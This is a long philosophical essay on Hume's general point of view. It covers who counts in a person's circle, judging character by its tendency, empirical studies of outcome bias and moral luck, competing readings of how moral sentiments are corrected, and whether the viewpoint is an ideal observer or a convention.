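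Loeb holds that we correct our feelings because conflicts between them make us uneasy. Kelly worries that, on this view, outsiders may drop out of moral thinking altogether, because if a society keeps some people out of sight, their treatment may never cause unease. She mentions enemies in wartime, the prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, and convicted felons, about whom the public knows little apart from their crimes. Loeb replies that taking up the shared position is a general rule, which people follow even where no conflict has arisen. He also distinguishes judging a prisoner from judging the people who mistreat him. A prisoner has his own circle of fellow inmates, family and friends, so his character can be good or bad even if the public never hears of him.

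That seems right about the prisoner's character, but Kelly's main concern is how insiders treat him. Loeb's response to this concern relies on better information, and on the point that virtue requires relatively little generosity to strangers, so that prejudice against them distorts "what is already a small pie". The second point would do little to reassure the stranger. It also concerns generosity, and the prisoner may have a greater need for protection from cruelty.

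### What can we ask of people?

The best defence of a narrow circle is that people can use it. Anyone who knows a man's family, friends and colleagues can find out how he treats them, but few people could trace the effects of his conduct on everyone in the country. Sayre-McCord makes this practical advantage central to his case for the general point of view. Loeb adds that ordinary people can take up this point of view without philosophical reflection, because a person's circle naturally comes to mind when they want a steadier judgment of him. The resulting judgments may be vague in borderline cases, but much ordinary moral judgment is vague too.

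A narrow circle also suits what people can do. Baier notes that two footnotes in the moral *Enquiry* recommend confining our efforts to those close to us, because benevolence without a limited object would be wasted. A doctor who tried to care equally for every patient in the world would probably take worse care of her own.

This defence works much better as an excuse for not helping strangers than for harming them. Helping 10,000 taxpayers would take more generosity than most people have, but leaving their money alone takes none. The limits of generosity are therefore a reason to judge a person's kindness by how he treats a few people, but not to ignore the damage he does to the rest. Hume's separate account of justice covers theft and fraud, but a defender of the circle needs something like Loeb's weights for cases like the zoning rule.

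### Strangers, future people and animals

Hume's most inclusive phrase comes from his discussion of the man whose skill in business wins our esteem (T 3.3.1.25). Hume says that this stranger's happiness concerns us no further than "the happiness of every human, and indeed of every sensible creature", meaning every creature able to feel. The phrase shows how far a spectator's sympathy can extend, but not that every such creature belongs to the circle of each person we judge.

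Strangers who deal with a person, such as a beggar who asks him for money, are in his circle while the dealings last. Other strangers matter mainly through the rules of justice, though on Loeb's reading they also count directly, with less weight.

People who do not yet exist cannot have dealings with anyone alive now. Suppose our official, instead of stealing, lawfully borrows a fortune and leaves the next century's taxpayers to repay it. Everyone he will ever meet may be better off. But Hume's psychology lets the spectator sympathise with those taxpayers. Hume says at T 3.3.1.20 that fertile land pleases us when we think of the happiness it would give inhabitants, even if nobody lives there. If we can sympathise with inhabitants who may never exist, we can sympathise with taxpayers who almost certainly will. Hume doesn't apply the point to future generations in this passage, and a rule that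 counted only people with an immediate connexion to the person judged would exclude them.

Animals fare better in one respect, because some of them live with us, and a carter has more to do with his horse than with most of his neighbours. Hume says our pity for the sufferers of cruelty turns into hatred of the person who is cruel (T 3.3.3.8), and this explanation could apply to animal sufferers too. But he does not mention animals there, and his examples of relations in the ultimate test are all human. Unlike the taxpayers, animals also cannot rely on justice. At EPM 3.18 Hume says we would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to creatures far too weak to resist us, and he thinks this is plainly our situation with regard to animals. On his account, then, a cruel carter is vicious because he is inhumane rather than unjust. An animal that nobody deals with, such as a fish that dies when a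 distant factory pollutes its river, counts only through the spectator's general sympathy.

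## Virtue in rags: judging a character by its tendency

People still admire a generous man after his enemies have locked him alone in a dungeon. Hume writes that "Virtue in rags is still virtue" (T 3.3.1.19), and that the love it wins follows a man into "a dungeon or desart" where he can no longer act on his virtue. Yet a spectator who judges a man by sympathising with those around him seems to have no basis for judging the prisoner, who has no one around him to please or harm.

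Hume presents this as a second objection to his account of approbation. If we approve of generosity because we share the pleasure it gives, we should approve only when it gives some. The objector treats generosity as a means to other people's happiness, and argues that a means which never achieves its end cannot get any merit from it. Hume's reply to the variability objection does not answer this one. Imagining ourselves close to a distant person makes up for the distance, but if we imagine ourselves close to a generous prisoner, we still find no benefits to share.

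### From the trait to its usual effect

Hume answers that we respond to what a thing is fitted to do (T 3.3.1.20). A well-planned house pleases us even when we know that nobody will ever live in it, and we call a strong, active-looking man handsome even if he is in prison for life. Likewise, a character fitted to benefit society pleases us even when outside circumstances prevent it from doing so. We approve of the trait's tendency, the effect it usually has, whether or not it has that effect in a given case.

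Sympathy still needs a pleasure to share, and Hume thinks the imagination supplies one through general rules. These are habits of association that carry the mind from a kind of cause to its usual effect, even when we know the effect is absent. His example in Book 1 is a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles when he looks down although he knows the iron will hold him (T 1.3.13.10). In the man's experience great heights and falls have gone together, so the sight of the ground brings up a vivid idea of falling. His height is, in Hume's terms, a "superfluous" circumstance, because it causes no fall while something supports him. Such circumstances still affect the imagination when they are numerous, remarkable and often found together with the essential ones (T 1.3.13.9).

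Chamberlain, in *Hume’s “General Rules”*, explains why the man stays afraid even though he knows he is safe. On his reading, a general rule is a causal belief that forms too quickly for the man's other beliefs to affect it. His fear then keeps his eyes on the ground, and the sight of the ground brings back the idea of falling. He cannot reason the idea away, but he can look at the bars instead, which will strengthen the idea that he is safe.

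Something similar happens to a spectator who thinks of the prisoner. He recognises the man's generosity, and since he has often seen generous people make others happy, an idea of happy people comes to mind. Sympathy turns this idea into a faint pleasure, which produces approbation. The spectator never believes that the prisoner is helping anybody, but Hume holds that the imagination has its own passions, which something less than belief can arouse.

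He supports this with other cases in which we react to an effect we know will not happen. Words that are hard to pronounce grate on us when we read them silently (T 3.3.1.22), and a building that looks about to topple is ugly even if we are sure it is solid (T 3.3.1.23). Our dislike of the building's look differs from the fear of someone standing under a wall he thinks unsafe. Feelings of these two kinds can oppose each other without cancelling out. People may find an enemy city's fortifications beautiful because they are strong, and also wish them destroyed. Similarly, a soldier might esteem an enemy officer's courage while hoping he is captured.

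### Esteem and prejudice

General rules seem a poor basis for esteem, because Hume also traces prejudice to them. He says that people who have decided an Irishman cannot have wit will think him a dunce even while they enjoy his conversation (T 1.3.13.7). The man in the cage would do well to ignore his trembling, and if our admiration for the prisoner comes from the same habit, perhaps we should ignore that admiration too.

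Hume thinks we correct bad general rules with other general rules. When we look back over how our minds have worked, we notice that some of these quick associations have often misled us, and we learn to separate causes from circumstances that merely accompany them (T 1.3.13.11–12). He admits that this is paradoxical, since following general rules is an unphilosophical way to reason, yet "'tis only by following them that we can correct this". In *What the Wise Ought Believe*, Hickerson (2013) accordingly takes general rules to be natural principles of belief that thoughtful people can refine.

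Such reflection removes the prejudice against the Irishman, because nationality doesn't make anyone dull. It also lets the man in the cage conclude that he will not fall. In the prisoner's case, it removes only the idea that he is doing good now. Generosity does cause happiness when nothing blocks it, and the admirer doesn't need to be right about anything more.

Hume also has a practical reason for ignoring the dungeon. He concedes at T 3.3.1.21 that we feel livelier sympathy and stronger pleasure when good fortune lets a good disposition take effect. But we do not call the lucky man more virtuous, because we know that a change of fortune could make his benevolence powerless, and so "we separate, as much as possible, the fortune from the disposition". Otherwise a man would lose his merit when he was arrested and regain it when he was released. Hume likens this to the correction for distance,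 which Chamberlain thinks general rules make unnecessary.

### Working out a tendency

Suppose a man's generosity does other people 10 units of good in nine situations out of ten and none in the tenth, when he is in prison. Its tendency can be measured by the average, (9 × 10 + 1 × 0) ÷ 10 = 9. A cheerful man's jokes do 2 units of good wherever he is, including prison. If both men are in prison, a spectator who judges by results ranks the cheerful man higher, by 2 to 0, while one who judges by tendency ranks the generous man higher, by 9 to 2.

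In Hume's account, though, the imagination passes to a trait's usual effect, which here is 10, rather than to its average effect. Chamberlain argues that we can express general rules only in sentences like "fires cause heat", which state no proportion. If the man's generosity did good in only six situations out of ten, the average would fall to 6, but a spectator might still picture the full 10. General rules can therefore explain why we esteem the prisoner at all, but comparing him accurately with other people takes some deliberate thought about how often each trait helps.

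### Which situations count?

The figure of 9 also depends on which ten situations we choose. Consider a woman who always answers officials' questions fully and truthfully. In a country with honest courts, her candour might be worth 10 to others in nine situations out of ten, as before. Under a government that hunts dissidents, it might be worth 10 in three situations, when the police are looking for ordinary thieves, and −10 in seven, when her answers send innocent neighbours to prison. Its tendency is then 3 − 7 = −4. A spectator who takes a share *p* of the situations from the second country and the rest from the first gets 9 − 13*p*, so her candour changes from a virtue to a vice when *p* rises above about 0.69.

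Hume distinguishes a trait's "natural tendency" from the "particular accidents" that block it (T 3.3.1.19). In a footnote to EPM 5.41 he points out that we would call a peach tree good even if snails had destroyed its fruit. This explains why we still admire a virtuous person confined to a dungeon, but it doesn't settle the case of a corrupt government. Where most officials are corrupt, candour usually does harm, and its good results are the accidents. Hume's requirement that everything in a beautiful object be "compleat in the object itself" (T 3.3.1.20) doesn't help either, because whether an object is well contrived can depend on its surroundings. A house built to trap the sun's heat suits Edinburgh but not Naples.

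Experience might settle the range of situations, since general rules come from habit. But spectators with different experience will count different situations. An Englishman used to honest magistrates will warm to the woman's candour while her neighbours dread it, and they will contradict each other much as if each had kept to his own point of view. The Englishman could resolve this by placing himself among her neighbours, as the general point of view requires anyway, and counting the situations that arise in her country. Her candour is then a vice there, though it would be a virtue in England. But if a spectator has to use the situations that people actually face, it is hard to see why he may ignore the dungeon when he judges a man serving a life sentence, who will face no other situation.

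Hume is clearer about justice. Single acts of justice often do harm, as when a judge takes from a poor man to give to a rich one (T 3.3.1.12), or when an honest borrower repays a miser or a "seditious bigot" (T 3.2.2.22). The whole scheme is useful, but only if people in general keep to it. So to judge a man's honesty about debts, we should consider a society in which most people pay what they owe.

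In the moral *Enquiry*, Hume says that the ancients praised men who killed tyrants, but that history has since shown that assassination makes rulers more suspicious and cruel (EPM 2.19). He concludes that Brutus is a bad model to imitate, though he makes some allowance for the prejudices of Brutus's time. This suggests that we should judge any trait by everything experience has so far shown about it, and be gentler with people who could not have known it. That is probably the most defensible rule to draw from Hume, but it does not fix the share *p*. The omission hardly matters for kindness, which does good under nearly any government. It matters more for candour, obedience and trust, which other people can easily turn to bad purposes.

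### Do people separate the fortune from the disposition?

On Hume's account, then, our general verdicts leave fortune out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested something close to this. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student rated this decision twice, at different points in the list, once when told the operation had succeeded and once when told the man had died. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across seven such pairs, the average gap was 0.70. Students rated the lucky decision higher in 44% of pairs, the unlucky one higher in 9%, and the two equally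 in the rest.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, so the students would have had a fair reason to consider the outcome if they had not known the odds. But they did know them. The researchers questioned eight of the students afterwards. Seven said that outcomes should not count, although their own ratings showed the bias, and one was unsure.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments came closer to Hume's "disposition" by asking students to judge the physician rather than a decision. Students predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, knowing that somebody else performed the operations. The researchers excluded four students who thought that outcomes might be relevant to the prediction. The rest still gave predictions that were 3.4 points higher on average after good outcomes. In 62% of pairs, the predictions after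 good and bad outcomes were identical, so most of these judgments separated disposition from fortune.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, and found a larger gap. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread). When the patient himself made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Only 44 people thought they should ignore the outcome, and even they rated successes higher, by 1.71 to 0.96. Some of the others may have been thinking of the outcomes the patient risked rather than the one he got. Even so, these results count against Hume's claim that we leave fortune out of our general verdicts.

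Philosophers call this problem moral luck, where we seem to judge people by things they could not control. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, wrote two stories about mothers who each leave a two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Beth returns to find her son where she left him, and Anna finds hers drowned. They gave 196 people one story each. Those who read about Anna judged her more harshly than the others judged Beth, by 0.44 standard deviations for wrongness, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for deserved punishment.

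Another 95 people read both stories and rated both women. This time 89% gave them the same rating for wrongness and 87% for blame, though only 64% did so for punishment. Kneer and Machery found a similar pattern among 320 people who read about two toymakers, both of whom use paint without testing it for lead. Of these, 89% gave both toymakers the same rating for wrongness, 83% for blame and 55% for punishment.

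Someone who reads only Anna's story is a little like the employer who knows his servant well and Brutus hardly at all. Seeing the two cases together seems to help people set fortune aside, much as imagining a closer view helps them set distance aside. Comparison may also just prompt people to look consistent. Many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. But when Kneer and Machery asked 121 people who had read no stories whether, in the abstract, two people whose conduct differs only in its luck are equally blameworthy, about three quarters said yes. Hume's claim therefore holds up fairly well for blame when people compare cases, at least among the mostly Western participants in these studies. Kneer and Machery note that people rarely get to compare cases this way in ordinary life.

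Kneer and Machery think that people who see only one story misjudge the odds. In a further experiment with 566 people, those who read about Anna put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, and those who read about Beth put it at 47%. The researchers attribute the difference to hindsight bias, the habit of thinking, once something has happened, that it was likely all along. If they are right, Anna's readers overestimate the danger of her kind of carelessness, and Hume can treat their excess blame like any other feeling based on a factual mistake.

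The heart patient case is harder to explain in this way. Aiyer and colleagues required participants to answer correctly that 8% of patients died from the operation before rating the decision, and the ratings still differed by more than a point when the physician had made it. Some participants may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story mentioned, as Baron and Hershey concede. Those who didn't suspect this rated him lower despite knowing the odds.

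## What gets corrected: feelings, beliefs or words

Hume expected people to fall short of their own standards, as Baron and Hershey's students did when they let luck affect their ratings. At T 3.3.1.16 he writes that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least to correct "our language, where the sentiments are more stubborn and inalterable". He says at T 3.3.1.21 that the passions "do not always follow our corrections", though the corrections are enough to regulate "our abstract notions". At T 3.3.3.2 he adds that our love and hatred do not always follow these general notions, but that the notions are good enough for conversation, the pulpit, the theatre and the schools.

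So a person can call a distant man excellent without warming to him. Hume is less clear about what has changed in the person who does this. *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume* argues that carefully chosen quotations can make Hume seem to support almost any modern theory of moral judgment, and his theory of correction can be read just as selectively.

### Four readings

In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the employer has a sentiment of strength 4 for his servant and only 1.8 for Brutus, whose merit is 9. After the correction he calls Brutus the better man. Whether his feelings, his beliefs or only his words have changed depends on how we read Hume.

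| Reading | His approbation of Brutus | Why he ranks Brutus first |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Rises from 1.8 towards 9 | He now feels more for Brutus |
| Belief | Stays at 1.8 | He believes it would be 9 at close range |
| Speech | Stays at 1.8 | People have settled on talking this way |
| Chamberlain's | Was 9 all along | He voices his approbation and leaves out his love for the servant |

The feeling reading is an old one. Stewart (1976), in *The Moral Point of View*, takes Hume to hold that moral feelings arise only in someone who has taken up a general point of view. Korsgaard (2008), in *The General Point of View*, says that Hume bases moral judgments on sentiments we feel when we contemplate a person from that point of view. The reading has good support at T 3.3.1.30, where Hume says that the pleasures of the person judged and those connected with him "alone produce that particular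 feeling" on which moral distinctions depend. The correction can change more than a feeling's strength. If a manager has just criticised a clerk, an observer who shares only the clerk's distress may disapprove of the manager, and then come to approve of her after thinking about the rest of the office.

However, imagination may not strengthen the feeling enough. Hume says that sympathy with the people around a stranger is "far from being as lively" as our concern for ourselves and our friends (T 3.3.1.18). If the employer pictures himself beside Brutus and his feeling rises only to 3, his feeling for the servant is still stronger.

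The belief reading doesn't have this problem. Chamberlain quotes the Hume scholar Elizabeth Radcliffe, who describes it as the view that a verdict expresses a belief about "how we would feel" without the influence of our own perspective. Hume comes very close to saying this himself. He explains that when we say we blame an ancient crime as much as a recent one, we mean that "we know from reflection" that the ancient crime would excite equally strong disapproval if it were as near (T 3.3.1.18). He also says "we know" when he discusses the beautiful face and Brutus.

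The speech reading rests mainly on T 3.3.1.16, but Hume mentions language there as a fallback, after the words "or at least". The reading also doesn't explain how the speaker knows what to say. To talk as though he had stayed in one position, he needs a belief about how things look from that position. He could do without that belief only when copying what other people have already said.

### Cohon's two difficulties

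Rachel Cohon finds two difficulties in the view that a corrected verdict is a belief about what we would feel.

A belief of this kind is causal, like the belief that a fire would warm me if I moved closer. I reach it by generalising from experience, which Hume counts as the work of reason. Yet he insists that our approbation of moral qualities "most certainly is not deriv'd from reason" (T 3.3.1.15). If the verdict on Brutus is just a causal belief, then it is derived from reason, which contradicts Hume's claim.

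The other difficulty is explaining why anyone would take up the shared position. An astronomer waits for a clear night because she will see the star more accurately. Hume cannot say that the shared position gives us more accurate feelings, because he holds that feelings do not represent anything. He says people who judged from their own positions would constantly contradict each other, but on his theory two feelings cannot contradict each other, any more than my thirst contradicts your lack of it.

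Cohon argues that a feeling and a belief arise together. Whenever we consider someone's character from the common point of view, we actually feel approbation or disapprobation, which may merge with the feeling we already had or stay separate from it. At the same time we form a causal belief about the love, hatred, pride or humility that the trait will produce. Beliefs, unlike feelings, can be false and can contradict each other, and relying on false ones leads to serious practical trouble. For example, two merchants may be thinking of hiring the same agent, who has flattered one and snubbed the other. If each predicts from his own feelings how the agent will get on with customers, at least one of them will be wrong and may lose money.

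Cohon's account fits Hume's remark about stubborn sentiments, since the old feeling can persist while the new one guides what we say. It also gives people a reason to take up the shared position. It works less well for comparisons. If the employer's new feeling for Brutus reaches only 3, his feelings rank the servant first while his belief ranks Brutus first. Hume's text supports going by the belief, because he appeals to what we know about how we would respond at close range. Cohon's account keeps a real feeling in every moral judgment, but for remote people we probably have to rely on the belief to decide who is better.

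### Chamberlain's argument

Chamberlain denies that moral sentiments vary in the first place. His argument runs as follows:

1. When we recognise a trait as generosity, general rules and sympathy automatically produce approbation, as they do for the man in the dungeon.
2. Approbation is a calm passion. Violent passions come from detailed ideas of particular things, while calm ones come from "general notions", ideas of a thing merely as one of its kind.
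3. Approbation therefore always depends on the kind of trait, and its strength depends only on how much happiness we associate with that kind.

If this is right, distance makes no difference to approbation, and nothing needs correcting.

Hume gives the first step, at least for virtue that has no chance to act. The second relies on his story about the Athenians, who had to vote on a plan after being told only that it would greatly benefit them and that it was unjust. They rejected it. Hume explains that they knew the benefit only "under the general notion of advantage", so it tempted them less violently than the details would have (T 2.3.6.4). Chamberlain's example is a man who expects a delicious meal and then learns that it will be pizza. He may think pizza is no more delicious than what he was expecting, but his joy is livelier because he now has particular tastes to look forward to.

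These cases show that general ideas rouse less violent passions than detailed ones do. They do not show that every calm passion comes from a general idea, or that a general idea moves everyone equally. *A Philosopher in his Closet* (Gill 2020) opens with a passage in which Hume describes a philosopher alone in his study, whose "general abstract view" of human characters leaves his mind so cold that he "scarce feels the difference between vice and virtue". If general notions were enough to produce full approbation, he would feel the difference as well as anyone.

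Chamberlain could reply that a calm passion causes so little agitation that the philosopher might have it without noticing. He says something similar about EPM 5.34, where a well-written history of cruelty makes us more indignant than the bare facts, though the facts alone convince us that the man was wicked. But if we cannot detect the uniform sentiment by how it feels, our main evidence for it is the uniform verdicts it is supposed to explain. In the experiments on distant wrongs, those verdicts were not quite uniform. Chamberlain would have to say that people who judged a distant theft less harshly were letting some other passion influence their answers.

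Several passages in the *Treatise* are awkward for Chamberlain, not only T 3.3.1.21. He also reads T 3.3.1.18 as implying that we correct "sentiments of disapprobation", and argues that this is inconsistent with Hume's account of where approbation comes from. There are other such passages he doesn't count, such as T 3.3.1.16, which begins with the claim that "all sentiments of blame or praise are variable". Chamberlain leaves open whether Hume accepted the usual view in the *Treatise*, and makes his claim only about the *Enquiry*.

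The evidence in EPM is better, though still mixed. At EPM 5.41, Hume says we feel a "more passionate regard" for a good statesman in our own country than for an equally good one abroad, yet admit that their merit is equal, because "judgment" corrects our unequal emotions. Chamberlain takes "judgment" to mean a calm passion, because Hume says at EPM 6.15 that people wrongly credit reason with what their calm passions do. A footnote to the statesman passage mentions correcting our "lively sentiments of love and approbation", and Chamberlain stresses the word "lively", which suits violent passions. That reading is strained, because the phrase explicitly includes approbation.

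His strongest passage is EPM 9.6. A man who calls someone his enemy or rival speaks "the language of self-love", but if he calls him vicious or depraved, he expresses sentiments that he expects his audience to share. Chamberlain takes choosing the common point of view to be simply choosing the second vocabulary. Bohlin (2014), in *Effects on the Mind as Objects of Reasoning*, instead concludes from this passage that people who disagree in the second vocabulary owe each other an argument.

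Chamberlain leaves reasoning a smaller job, finding the right word for a trait. He imagines a colleague who never spends money on social activities. I think of him as prudent and approve. When you point out that he takes little interest in other people, I start to think of him as selfish and automatically disapprove. This example weakens the claim that no correction is needed. The colleague's friends will tend to call him prudent and his rivals will tend to call him selfish, so the bias that Chamberlain removes from the sentiment can return in the choice of word. People still have to set their own position aside before they name the trait.

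### Can a corrected judgment move anyone?

Hume's best-known argument against the rationalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is that moral distinctions do not come from reason alone, because morality influences what we do and reason alone cannot. The argument seems to imply that a corrected verdict will not move us if it is only a belief about what we would feel.

Radcliffe (2006) thinks that Hume can avoid this. She argues that the details of his psychology allow moral judgments both to be beliefs and to motivate, whereas on the usual view beliefs and desires are separate states, and a belief cannot motivate on its own. Book 1 of the *Treatise* gives her some support, since Hume seems to say there that beliefs about coming pleasure or pain cause the passions that make us act (T 1.3.10). But the belief about Brutus is different, because the employer believes that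 he would feel great admiration if he stood beside Brutus, and he knows he never will. Such a belief has more influence when it concerns the judge's own conduct, because he can't get away from himself. Hume says that a man whose character is dangerous to others "can never be satisfied with himself" as long as he is aware of it (T 3.3.1.26).

If Cohon (2019) is right in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith*, replacing the belief with a feeling does not solve the problem. She argues that approbation resembles pride and love, in which we assess a person, and not desire, in which we pursue something. She judges that the sprinter Florence Griffith Joyner was a great athlete, but does not want to be like her and does not even like running. We also approve of people who died long ago, for whom we can do nothing. According to Cohon, a later book by Radcliffe defends the opposite view.

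If approbation is not itself a motive, it must influence action some other way. Hume describes one at T 3.3.1.31, where moral sentiments produce love or hatred, which bring a desire to make the person happy or miserable. But he also says that the correction often fails to change these passions. I may sincerely judge a stranger to be a better man than my friend and still do a favour for my friend rather than for the stranger. On Cohon's view, there need be nothing wrong with my judgment, even though it has not changed my affections.

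Yet Hume also thinks that the interests we share from the common position, though fainter than our own, can offset them "even in practice", because they are constant and universal (T 3.3.1.30). Suppose a mayor sells favours. Five shopkeepers gain, and each is drawn to him with a strength of 6, while five others lose, and each is set against him with a strength of 6. All ten also feel a calm disapproval of strength 2 when they think about everyone he deals with. Across the town the private feelings cancel, since 5 × 6 − 5 × 6 = 0, and the shared disapproval adds up to 10 × 2 = 20. Constancy works in a similar way over time. If the mayor's favours go to different people each year, a shopkeeper's private feelings will swing back and forth while his calm disapproval stays the same.

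This explains how faint feelings could prevail in a town meeting. It explains less about a single shopkeeper who is profiting this year, since he is still drawn to the mayor by 6 − 2 = 4. For him Hume needs strength of mind, in which a calm passion prevails over a violent one. A calm passion can prevail once it has become a settled habit (T 2.3.4.1). If years of practice raised the shopkeeper's calm disapproval from 2 to 7, it would outweigh his gain without feeling any more intense. Hume evidently thought this unusual, because he says we can seldom bring ourselves to be so impartial (T 3.3.1.18). When he reworked the passage about the heart for the *Enquiry*, however, he added that moral differences still have "a considerable influence" (EPM 5.42). The speech reading cannot easily account for this influence, since correcting only his words would give the shopkeeper nothing to weigh against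 his profits.

### Speaking correctly and feeling nothing

Suppose a preacher has condemned cruelty every Sunday for thirty years, always in the right terms, but no longer feels anything when he does it. It is unclear whether he is judging cruelty or only reporting how other people feel about it. The same doubt arises about machines that talk about morals.

On the belief reading, the preacher judges as well as anyone, provided he still believes that people near the cruelty would be horrified. Chamberlain takes Hume to be an emotivist, for whom a moral judgment expresses an emotion, so a preacher with no emotion to express would not be judging at all. But Chamberlain would probably doubt that the preacher feels nothing. If he really thinks of the acts as cruel, he should automatically feel disapproval, even if he hardly notices it.

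Cohon's view falls between these. She thinks our moral ideas are copies of moral feelings we have had, and Swanton, in a review of Cohon's *Hume's Morality*, agrees with her that such copies can be true or false. The preacher felt disapproval once and kept the idea of it, so he can still judge, much as someone in a dark room can remember that the curtains are red. A man who had never felt disapproval would be more like someone blind from birth who has learned that blood is red. What he says may be correct, but he learned it from other people.

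Such a man could predict many moral verdicts if he observed people carefully. Hume found that people approve of traits that are useful or agreeable to someone, and that generalisation can be applied to cases nobody has discussed. He would do worse where usefulness and agreeableness conflict and people's reactions are still unformed, because he would have no reaction of his own to consult. Bohlin argues that moral disagreements are open to argument only among people who share certain dispositions to feel. Someone without sympathy could follow every step of an argument about cruelty and still have no reason of his own to accept its conclusion.

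A feeling alone is not enough for moral judgment either. On Hume's theory, a passion represents nothing, so its object can only be whatever it makes us think of. Cohon imagines that Andrew has lied to her while wearing a knit cap. Her anger may bring the cap to mind as well as Andrew, but she is not angry at the cap. To blame Andrew, she has to connect her feeling with his lie, which requires a belief about what caused the feeling.

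## Convention or ideal observer: what kind of standard the viewpoint sets

When the employer ranks Brutus above his own servant, he treats the general point of view as the right place to judge from. Philosophers disagree about what makes it right. Some think Hume's spectator comes close to being a perfect judge. Others think people needed a common position and settled on this one because they could all adopt it.

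### The perfect judge

An ideal observer theory holds that an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. Roderick Firth gave the best-known defence in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). As Kawall explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), the observer's approval makes the action right; the observer does not detect a rightness that was already there.

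The theory therefore cannot describe the observer as someone who gets moral questions right, because that would define rightness in terms of itself. Firth instead listed traits that involve no moral notions. His observer knows all non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly. He has no stake in the outcome, feels no passion for or against particular people, and judges consistently. Firth accepted that any plausible account of him would be "a partial description of God".

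Richard Brandt, who held a version of the theory, thought it had several merits. It gives feeling a central place in ethics and still allows moral opinions to be correct or incorrect. It explains how two people can agree about what someone did but disagree about whether it was wrong. It also explains why we value advice from informed and impartial people, and why we give up opinions we trace to self-interest.

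A sentimentalist would want all that ideal observer theory offers, so it makes sense that philosophers have looked for the theory in Hume. Firth and John Rawls both did, according to Sayre-McCord's *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* (1994). Hume defines virtue as "whatever mental action or quality gives to a spectator the pleasing sentiment of approbation" (EPM App1.10). He can hardly mean just any spectator, and his essay on taste describes a judge with fine faculties and no prejudice.

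The next paragraph of the *Enquiry* (EPM App1.11) can seem to require full information, but it requires only what we ask of a jury. Hume contrasts moral deliberation with geometry, where a reasoner infers an unknown relation in a figure from the known ones. Before blaming a man, he says, we must know "all the circumstances of the case", and we should suspend judgment while any important one is in doubt. Jurors likewise need to know whether the defendant thought the gun was loaded, but not everything that will ever follow from the shot.

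### A standard that people can reach

Sayre-McCord thinks that an ideal observer would defeat Hume's purpose. People take up a common position because they need a standard that will bring their judgments into agreement. Nobody can take up the ideal observer's position, and nobody knows enough about the long-term effects of a person's character to estimate how the observer would react, so people who disagree about those effects will disagree in the same way about the observer's reactions.

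Suppose, with invented numbers, that two townspeople are judging a mill owner's restless ambition. They agree that ambition like his usually does 50 units of good to the people around him. One thinks it also does 300 units of good to the rest of the world over a century, and the other thinks it does 300 units of harm. They arrive at 350 and −250 if they estimate how an all-knowing observer would react, but both arrive at 50 if they consider only his circle.

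They agree because they have left out what they disagreed about, which may matter more than what they kept. Sayre-McCord expects this complaint from anyone who already believes that all pleasure is valuable, whoever feels it. He answers that such a person has to explain why we should care about people with whom we have no sympathy. This answer works less well against the townspeople, because Hume thinks they can sympathise with strangers, and even with the imaginary inhabitants of an empty field.

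On this reading the general point of view is a kind of convention. Hume uses the word for an arrangement that people keep to because it suits them all, though they have promised nothing, as when two men row a boat together (T 3.2.2.10). He explains justice in this way, and Sayre-McCord extends the explanation to moral judgment as a whole. People would warm to kindness without any convention, but they need one before they can count kindness as a virtue.

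Such a convention need not be arbitrary. People have good reasons for judging colours by daylight and normal human eyes, but they might change the standard if they came to see ultraviolet light. Sayre-McCord thinks the favoured position in moral judgment needs the same kind of defence.

Kawall replies that critics exaggerate how little we can know about an ideal observer's reactions. We can predict that an informed and impartial observer would disapprove of torture, just as we can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. We can also learn from admirable people. Kawall's example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. If a well-informed and virtuous woman thought this worth doing, an ideal observer would probably approve of it. Firth, moreover, was explaining what rightness is, and never advised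 people to imitate his observer when they make decisions.

Kawall also doubts that the general point of view is much easier to reach. A good hypocrite will deceive spectators who rely on what people generally know about his motives, and knowing his real motives would require powers that human beings lack. A politician's circle may be a whole nation. Two spectators who disagree may also each claim to have taken the proper position.

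These replies show that an ideal observer could set a standard of truth even if people often misjudged it, but they do less to show that the observer could settle disputes. Nobody in the town disagrees about torture, and admirable people would probably disagree about the mill owner as much as everyone else. Confining the question to his circle reduces the number of facts in dispute, though it does not expose a hypocrite. Sayre-McCord grants that our best estimates of the ideal observer's reactions might resolve our conflicts, though he thinks this unlikely. He also mentions a compromise that Simon Blackburn suggested to him, in which the observer considers only the usual effects of a type of character. That would help with the generous prisoner, whose misfortune is an accident, but the townspeople disagree about the usual effects of ambition.

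### Is Hume justifying anything?

Rachel Cohon thinks that Hume introduces the general point of view to explain why people's moral judgments agree as much as they do, not to show that the judgments are justified. Ben-Moshe objects that Hume clearly cares about correctness, because he writes of "a right or a wrong taste in morals" (T 3.2.8.8) and of a "just sentiment of morals" (ST 4). The phrase in the *Treatise* is weak evidence, because it comes from a footnote in which Hume puts off the question of what it could mean and adds that people's feelings are uniform enough to make the question unimportant. The phrase in the essay is stronger evidence. Hume uses it to condemn the Koran, which he accuses, with obvious hostility, of judging actions only by whether they help or harm believers. Whether or not the accusation is fair, Hume is criticizing a moral outlook there, not merely explaining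 why people agree.

Gill takes a position close to Cohon's. He accepts that the general point of view helps people understand one another and live in harmony, and that Hume valued both. But he thinks Hume mentions these benefits only to explain how the standard developed, whereas Sayre-McCord takes them as reasons to endorse it. Gill and Sayre-McCord therefore disagree mostly about Hume's intentions. Gill says that Hume would not object to Sayre-McCord's justification, and that it is consistent with Hume's theory.

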